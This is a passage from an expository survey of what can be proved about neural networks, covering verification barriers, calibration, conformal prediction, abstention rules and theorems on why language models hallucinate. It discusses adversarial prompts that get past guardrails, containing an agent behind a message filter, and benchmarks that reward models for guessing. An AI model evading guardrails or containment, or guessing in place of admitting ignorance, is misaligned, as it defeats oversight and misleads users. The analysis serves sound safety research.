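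The contrast persists with newer tools. De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers still can't certify attack-trained networks in a reasonable time. De Palma reduced the accuracy lost in certified training by having the certifiable network imitate the internal features of an attack-trained one.

### The relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues also asked how tight fast bounds can get if the verifier encloses each ReLU separately. The tightest convex shape around the bent graph of a ReLU is a triangle. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the small network of the previous section, triangles gave an upper bound of 3 when the true maximum was 2.

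The same limit applies to another family of methods, which keep the true ReLU but allow a mismatch between its input and output, add a penalty for the mismatch, and search for the penalties that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that this bound equals the best bound from the triangle relaxation. The penalties are linear, and a linear function has the same minimum on the ReLU's graph as on the triangle, because all three corners of the triangle lie on the graph.

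They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible triangle bounds for real networks. For the attack-trained digit classifier, a standard fast method guaranteed only that robust error was at most 71.34%. The best triangle bound lowered this to 61.59%, but the exact verifier had already shown that the error was at most 34.37%. No triangle method could therefore close most of the gap between the fast method's bound and the exact verifier's for this network.

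A network that computes the larger of two numbers shows the problem in its simplest form. With both inputs between 0 and 1,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The top of the triangle is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, so the bound on the output is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which can be as high as 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. A verifier can get a tighter bound by relating the ReLU to its separate inputs. Over this range, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never more than 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used tighter enclosures of this kind in a fast verifier that beat the best possible triangle method.

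Enclosing many neurons together helps, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the resulting bounds can still be inexact. In one of their examples, the first layer has two outputs, u₁ and u₂, which can equal (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1), because it lies halfway between them. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but a verifier that encloses one layer at a time can't prove any lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times larger.

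A verifier could avoid this by enclosing several layers at once. But Mao and colleagues showed that if it encloses only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, someone can defeat the method by adding layers that only copy their inputs. They checked all their proofs with the proof checker Lean.

The barrier applies to a single convex enclosure of the whole input region. Branch and bound avoids it by splitting the region into pieces small enough for exact bounds. Mao and colleagues proved that branch and bound never needs more pieces with the best layer-by-layer enclosures than with enclosures of single neurons, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The size of the gap also depends on the network. For the digit classifier with certified training, the best triangle bound was 17.24%, close to the exact 14.45%.

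### Overlapping classes

Even a perfect verifier could certify only the images on which a network is robust, and the data may limit how many of those there can be. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with those below 0.5 belonging to class A and the rest to class B. A classifier that switches at 0.5 is always right. But if its answer must also stay the same when the input moves by up to 0.05, it fails on every input between 0.45 and 0.55. That leaves 90% of inputs, and no other classifier can do better.

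Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, generalise this argument. The Bayes error of a classification problem is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. It is above zero when the classes overlap, as when an unclear photograph could show either a cat or a dog. Requiring robustness spreads each example's label over its neighbourhood, which blurs the classes into each other. Zhang and Sun prove that this never lowers the Bayes error and usually raises it.

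On an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes whose distributions were known exactly, the best possible ordinary accuracy was 91.46%, and the calculated ceiling on certified accuracy was 85.72%. A network with certified training reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Zhang and Sun calculated a ceiling of 67.49% for changes of up to 2 steps in 255. The best certified accuracy had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. This ceiling is much less reliable, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun had to estimate it from a few thousand examples per class in 3,072 dimensions, where such estimates are often poor. The network that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition has already reached 66.0%, with another 6.6% of images undecided. If a quarter of those are robust, its accuracy exceeds the estimated ceiling.

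Some researchers object that real images of different classes lie well apart, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators gave inconsistent labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but the ceiling depends on how many pairs of classes come within 2 steps of each other, which it doesn't establish.

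The limit also depends on how robustness is defined. Zhang and Sun consider a stricter version, in which every nearby input must receive its own true label. An input whose label is even slightly uncertain cannot pass. On the crescents, where nearly every input has some uncertainty, this lowered certified accuracy from 84.24% to almost zero. A looser definition has the opposite effect. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers whose answer must survive most small changes rather than all. Overlapping classes still impose a limit, but the paper's proof ties it to a much smaller neighbourhood around each input.

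### Rice's theorem and systems built for proof

The limits so far concern time, precision and accuracy. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, rules out a general method of verification. If some programs have a given property in their behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever sends a message to an outside address. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, with P's own messages switched off, and then sends a message outside. The new program sends its message only if P finishes. We could therefore use the algorithm to determine whether P finishes, which Turing proved impossible. A similar construction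 works for other properties.

The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory and time. A fixed neural network uses a limited amount of both, because it performs the same number of additions, multiplications and ReLUs on every input and then stops. If a specification is made of linear conditions, splitting every ReLU into its two cases will therefore always determine whether the network meets it, though this may take far too long.

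By contrast, an AI agent that runs a network in a loop, stores notes and executes code could carry out any program, including the one in the proof, if it had unlimited storage and time. No algorithm could then determine, for every such agent, whether it would ever send a message outside. Real storage is finite, so in principle a verifier could follow a closed machine until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But this is impractical because one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of about 8 billion possible states.

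*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the stronger claim that finite hardware doesn't help even in principle. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether some finite structure makes it true. But the theorem sets no upper limit on the size of those structures. A machine with a known amount of memory has a finite number of states to search, so the theorem doesn't make verifying it impossible, though the number of states is still a serious obstacle.

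The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that nobody needs to verify every program. Engineers can build systems in a form that makes proof possible and refuse to use anything they can't verify. The Linux operating system treats one kind of small add-on program this way. A checker accepts an add-on only if it can prove that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the checker also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass.

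Engineers can also constrain what the agent can do without proving anything about the agent itself. Suppose every message must pass through a small program that discards anything with an outside address. If the agent has no other way to send messages, a proof that this program works correctly guarantees that no agent behind it can send a message to an outside address. A limit on the number of steps guarantees that the agent stops.

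I find this reply convincing for properties that people can state exactly, such as "sends nothing outside" but not "sends nothing harmful". It also leaves open how much ability a system would lose if engineers designed all of it to be provable. Certified training already reduces the accuracy of small image classifiers, and Rice's theorem gives no estimate of the loss for an agent.

### Vassilev's theorem on guardrails

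Chatbots and agents usually have guardrails, which are filters and rules meant to block forbidden requests. Adversarial prompts are written to get past them. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to this setting and concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. The journal version appeared in May 2026, and NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, presented it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

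The main theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and no limit on prompt length, and a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. A "checker" receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The theorem is that, for any checker, some true statement has no proof that the checker accepts.

The argument follows one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of it for at least one x. A program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, then output that x. The only part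 of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, and writing down one million takes just 20 binary digits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n, yet it outputs an x that was proved to require a program longer than n. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker cannot accept a proof of the statement for any x.

The step from this result to guardrails is weak. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a guardrail can block a prompt without computing that length, as long as it can recognise that the prompt is forbidden. As written, the proof assumes some way of recognising forbidden prompts, because its search program runs through them one by one. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is also a simple counterexample to the broad conclusion, since it is finite and no adversarial prompt gets past it.

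Such a system would be useless, and Vassilev's definition of alignment requires it to process acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses that requirement. An argument that used it could reach a narrower conclusion. For example, if a policy forbids requests to run any program that would eventually delete a file, Rice's theorem implies that no filter can allow every harmless program and block every harmful one. A filter could still block every harmful program if it also refused some harmless ones.

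Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, and a table could in principle list the correct decision for each. Vassilev notes that the Earth doesn't have the resources to test them all. That is a strong practical objection to exhaustive testing, but it doesn't make proof logically impossible, since a verifier can cover a huge set of inputs without trying each one. Also, in one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. The checker is then right not to prove it, so this case doesn't supply the true but unprovable statement that the theorem is meant to establish.

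Even if the broad conclusion were correct, it would not conflict with the proofs that verifiers produce. Vassilev's claim is about every possible prompt and a policy that may depend on what the prompt means. A proof of local robustness covers one network, a precisely defined set of inputs and an exact condition on the output. A proof that a mail filter discards mail with outside addresses covers every prompt, because the filter's decision depends only on the address.

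Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make each new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

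## Theorems on calibration, coverage and when to abstain

Theorems about confidence, unlike a verifier's proof, concern averages over many cases. Most apply to models of any size because they use only a model's outputs, but they need assumptions about where the cases come from.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups with similar stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

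ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of the group's answers that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Then

ECE = ½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

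The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. For example, an evaluator might put all 100 of a model's answers into one group covering confidences from 80% to 100%. Fifty answers have 98% confidence and 42 of them are right, so the model is overconfident by 14 points. The other fifty have 82% confidence and 48 are right, so it is underconfident by 14 points. Across the whole group, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. If the evaluator put each set of fifty in its own group, the ECE would be 0.14.

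Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model states 70% confidence every time and each answer has its own group, a right answer leaves a gap of 0.3 and a wrong one a gap of 0.7. The ECE is then about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, although the model has no calibration error. An ECE figure means little unless the evaluator also reports the groups and how many answers each contains.

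ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. The two systems described earlier each got 700 of 1,000 questions right and both have an ECE of 0, even though one stated 70% every time and the other separated most of its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns each stated probability a penalty based on what happened. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The system that always states 70% averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The system that separates its answers averages 0.09, so the Brier score distinguishes the two systems, which ECE does not.

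A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score, suppose the forecaster believes the chance of being right is q but states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so overstating or understating one's confidence raises the expected penalty. Other plausible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the result instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p and would minimise it by stating 100%.

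The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It penalises confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and infinite at 100%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Language models learn to predict text by minimising a logarithmic score on the next word, which matters for the results on false statements below.

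Later training often uses a cruder reward, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this often makes calibration worse, and proposes adding a Brier score to the reward. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. Combining the two rewards prevents this. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, an answer with a chance q of being right has an expected reward of at most q − q(1 − q) = q², which the model gets by stating q as its confidence. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true confidence.

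### Temperature scaling

Developers can also correct confidence after training. A classifier usually turns its scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a positive number T, the temperature:

softmax(z/T)ₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a score of 4, "no entry" 2 and "speed limit" 0. At a temperature of T = 1, its confidence in "stop sign" is 87%. At T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 67%. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence above 87%. Dividing by a positive number and taking exponentials both keep the scores in the same order, so the network's answer and its accuracy don't change. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on labelled examples that the network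 hasn't trained on.

The method needs little data because it has only one number to choose, but it can correct only a general tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence. A higher temperature lowers the confidence of every answer and a lower one raises it, so no temperature can correct both errors of the model in the earlier example, which was overconfident at 98% and underconfident at 82%. A temperature that suits daytime photographs may also be wrong for photographs taken at night, and experiments on image models have measured how quickly calibration fails under such changes.

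### Split conformal prediction

Temperature scaling gives no guarantee for new cases. Conformal prediction does give one, but it returns a set of answers instead of a single answer. The guarantee is about coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a version called split conformal prediction, using the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Suppose the doctor wants the stated range to be wrong at most 10% of the time and has records of 99 earlier patients whom the model didn't train on. The method has four steps:

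1. Use the model to predict the result for each of the 99 patients.
2. Give each patient a score equal to the size of the model's error.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, report every value within that distance of the model's prediction.

If the 90th smallest error is 6 units and the model predicts a fall of 12 for the new patient, the range is 6 to 18.

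This works because of how the new patient's error ranks when added to the other 99. The doctor doesn't know that error yet, but if the new patient is no different in kind from the others, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The range contains the true result exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. The chance of that is 90 in 100, and ties can only raise it, so coverage is at least 90%.

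In general, with n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With eight cases and a 10% target, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the range includes every possible value. The calibration cases must be separate from the training data because models usually make smaller errors on examples they have trained on.

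The guarantee holds for any model, even a very bad one. Larger errors on the calibration cases produce wider ranges, but the coverage stays the same.

For classifiers, a common score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the true label. If the threshold is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with at least 15% confidence. A clear photograph might give the set {stop sign}, while a foggy one might give {stop sign, no entry, speed limit}. A car could slow down whenever the set contained more than one label.

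A car that acts only on sets with one label may be wrong more than 10% of the time, because the 90% coverage is an average over all sets. Suppose half of all photographs get a set containing every label, which can't be wrong, and the other half get a single label, which is wrong 20% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but when the car acts, it is wrong twice as often as its designers might expect. The designers should therefore control the error rate in those cases directly. One way is to choose a confidence cut-off on calibration data and calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that pass. For example, if 100 answers pass a cut-off fixed beforehand and none is wrong, the designers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. Trying several cut-offs on the same data requires a stricter calculation.

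### Exchangeability

The proof assumed that the new patient's error was equally likely to have any rank. This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable. The assumption fails if a clinic calibrates on adults and then starts treating children, or if a car calibrates by day and drives at night. The calculation can still be run, but the proof no longer guarantees 90% coverage.

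The probability also averages over the calibration data. A doctor who collected 99 unusually easy cases would get a threshold that was too low and would keep using it. If no scores are tied, long-run coverage varies between sets of 99 cases with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several methods that give guarantees for the particular calibration data in hand, though these guarantees still average over new cases.

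### Average coverage and individual coverage

The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so a patient can't use it to learn whether the range is reliable for someone like them. If coverage is 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which still satisfies a 90% guarantee. In a starker example from Barber and colleagues, the doctor's ranges are wrong for every patient under 25, but average coverage still reaches its target because coverage for older patients is above it.

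Coverage of 90% for each individual input would be better, but a theorem shows that no method can usefully guarantee it without assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, then its ranges have infinite average length at almost every input that has no chance of occurring twice. The doctor would learn nothing useful about the patient's blood pressure from such ranges. Barber and colleagues credit the theorem to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

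This is because the records almost certainly contain no earlier patient with the same age, weight and test results to every decimal place. A method can learn from similar patients only if similar patients respond similarly. This assumption is often sensible, and with enough data, methods that make it can approach individual coverage. But the guarantee must hold for every distribution, including those in which the result jumps at exactly this patient's measurements. The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur, such as a yes-or-no answer, because a method can learn from earlier cases with the same value.

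Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple way to get this is to require 99.5% coverage across all patients. Then even if all the errors fall within one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. But 99.5% coverage usually requires very wide ranges. They proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every group of that size, including arbitrary collections of unrelated patients.

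More useful guarantees are possible for groups that people name in advance. The simplest method calibrates each group separately. With 99 records of patients under 25, the doctor can find a threshold for them alone and guarantee them 90% coverage on average. Each group needs enough records of its own, and unnamed groups get no guarantee. Barber and colleagues also developed a version for overlapping groups, such as all patients within a certain distance of a given patient. They showed that the ranges may have to widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

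One partial remedy for shifting data is to give the calibration cases different weights, which a developer can do if they know how the mix of inputs has changed. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published this method in 2019. Suppose night photographs were 20% of the calibration cases but are 40% of those the car now takes. Each night case then gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each day case gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This restores the guarantee only if the weights are right and the relation between photographs and labels hasn't changed, as it would if a country redesigned its signs.

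In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another approach, which adjusts the threshold as results come in. In a simple version, the threshold rises by 0.009 whenever the prediction set misses the true label and falls by 0.001 whenever the set contains it, so nine successes cancel one miss. The threshold can't drift far, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. If it goes above 1, the set contains every label and the threshold falls again. If it goes below 0, the set is empty and always misses, so the threshold rises. Over a long period the rises and falls must roughly balance, so about one case in ten is a miss, however the data change. The method needs the true label after each case, and it can still miss many times in a row just after a sudden change. A good long-run average is also not enough for a self-driving car if a single miss can cause a crash.

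### When to abstain

A system that can decline to answer needs a rule for doing so. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 when t = 0.75 and 9 when t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

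The formula can also be solved for the confidence threshold. If a mistake does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is L/(1 + L). For example, if a wrong diagnosis does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, an automatic system should give a diagnosis only at 99% confidence or more. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970.

The rule assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model following the rule will answer when it is 80% confident. But if only 60% of those answers are right, it loses an average of 0.6 points on each. When the penalty is fixed, a developer could avoid this loss by testing different cut-offs and keeping the best. Calibrated confidence is more useful when the penalty varies between users, because each user can apply their own cut-off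 to the same confidence score.

Discrimination also affects the score. If mistakes cost 3 points, either of the two systems with 700 right answers out of 1,000 would score 700 − 900 = −200 by answering everything. The system that always states 70% is below the threshold every time, so it always abstains and scores 0. The other answers the 750 questions on which it states 90% and scores 675 − 3 × 75 = 450.

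A model may also fail to follow the abstention rule even when its confidence figures are useful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several language models barely changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. The models scored better when a separate program applied the threshold to their stated confidence, so developers don't have to leave the decision to the model.

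### Why calibrated language models state falsehoods

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that does this well will sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even if every statement in the training text is true.

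Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts that no general rule predicts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact and that the model writes without a prompt. Calibration here concerns how often the model writes things, rather than the confidence it states in an answer. Roughly, statements that a calibrated model writes with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average.

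Suppose 20% of the facts in new documents are missing from the training text. A calibrated model must then assign about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in that text. The training text offers no way to tell which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The share of training facts that appear exactly once gives a good estimate of how much a text leaves out, which nobody can count directly. I. J. Good published this method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The reasoning resembles the proof of conformal prediction. If the fact in the last training document appears nowhere else in the collection, it was new when it arrived. If the documents are exchangeable, any other document was just as likely to contain a fact found nowhere else. The share of facts that appear once therefore estimates how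 often the next document will contain a new fact.

The simplest form of Kalai and Vempala's result is

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. It holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, provided that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears once, a calibrated model should invent about half of what it writes about lunches.

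The third term can be large. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so 300F/H is 0.82 and the bound is useless unless nearly every birthday appears only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version that also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid answer, and its corresponding term is only 2/364. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time on similar prompts.

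They also proved a more general result by turning the language model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. With V valid statements, they show that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ.

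Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training distribution produce the statements that the classifier accepts. If the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, it gets half the test wrong, and the language model's error rate must be close to 100%. In this sense, generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it uses the logarithmic score. If a model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down would lower its penalty, so training would push it in that direction. Training would likewise push the probabilities up if their total were too low. Without this pressure, the bound would be weak.

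These theorems explain some hallucinations much better than others. Country capitals appear many times in large text collections, so the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorems also give no statistical reason for errors in sums, which follow rules that a model can learn. But titles of books and articles tend to appear many times too, and language models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their result gives no statistical reason for this and suggest that the models may have too little capacity to store every title.

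### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train language models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the scoring rule above with t = 0. Wrong answers lose no points, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random gains a point about once in 365 attempts, which is more than it would get by always admitting ignorance.

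They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading instructions may rate an admission of ignorance below an answer that contains factual errors. Their proposal is to state the cost of a mistake in the question itself, using the t/(1 − t) formula. (The 2025 paper gives the cost for t = 0.75 as 2, a misprint for 3.)

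OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of how scoring by accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. If each right answer added 1 point and each mistake subtracted 1, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

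*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, reports a test of a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 point per mistake, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

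The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. When wrong answers carried no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and Gemini's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. The safeguard now improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

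Right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing the best strategy, but it is less certain how much this scoring contributes to the hallucinations of actual chatbots. The experiment shows that a useful safeguard would appear as a decline in accuracy tables, but it doesn't show that any developer rejected one for that reason. Developers also use other tests and rewards, and OpenAI's guidelines already rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

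### Avoiding falsehoods by abstaining

Kalai and Vempala explicitly deny that hallucination is inevitable, though the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is easy to misread that way. They note that later training can reduce hallucinations by giving up some calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system says "I don't know" far more often than real text does and so isn't calibrated in the required sense.

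Such a system could still report calibrated confidence in its answers. A chatbot that gives each possible birthday a 1 in 365 chance makes no false claim, and neither does one that declines to answer. The theorem shows that a system cannot both imitate the statistics of text and avoid falsehoods. Someone who wants reliable answers from a chatbot has little reason to insist that it imitate those statistics.

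Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid falsehoods. They study the probability that a model, calibrated or not, gives to statements outside its training text. Suppose the world contains at most 1,000 true statements and the training text leaves out a million possible ones. If all the missing statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a 0.1% chance. Then, with 99% probability, at least 90% of what the model writes beyond its training text is false. In this framework, a model can avoid falsehoods entirely only by never going beyond statements it has seen.

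The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training text. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while allowing the model to say new things. Their result is compatible with abstention, since "I don't know" can be one of the statements in the training text.

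A model that is allowed to abstain can therefore avoid this kind of error, but it will answer fewer questions. To stay useful, it has to abstain on the right questions. For an arbitrary fact, this means determining whether the training text contained it. A database can look for an entry, but a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, not in a list it can search, so it can only estimate whether it has the answer.

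## What verifiers have proved in competitions, and how often they err

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Its results are the best public record of what verifiers can prove, and they show some of the verifiers' mistakes.

### ACAS Xu

The competition's oldest test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and engineers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with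 the lowest score.

In their 2017 paper on Reluplex, Katz and colleagues gave exact conditions for the property mentioned earlier, about an intruder straight ahead and approaching:

- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- It lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 would be exactly opposite.
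- The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. At those speeds the two aircraft would close the gap in under a second. A proof of this property therefore doesn't cover the earlier moments when a warning would be more useful, so engineers would need further specifications for those.

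The benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 specifications. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per specification. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 within that limit, and each found that 139 hold and 47 fail. Katz and colleagues meant some of the properties for only some of the networks, so a failure isn't always a fault in the network.

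Better algorithms explain much of this speed-up, but computers have also become faster, and developers have had years to tune their tools on the same 186 problems. Some of the problems are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026, settled 92 of the 186 by searching for counterexamples and then trying linear bounds without splitting.

### Rules and results in 2025

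The organisers run every verifier on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each specification has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark normally total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. Under the abstention rule in the previous section, a verifier should therefore give a verdict only if it is more than 15/16 (about 94%) likely to be right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100.

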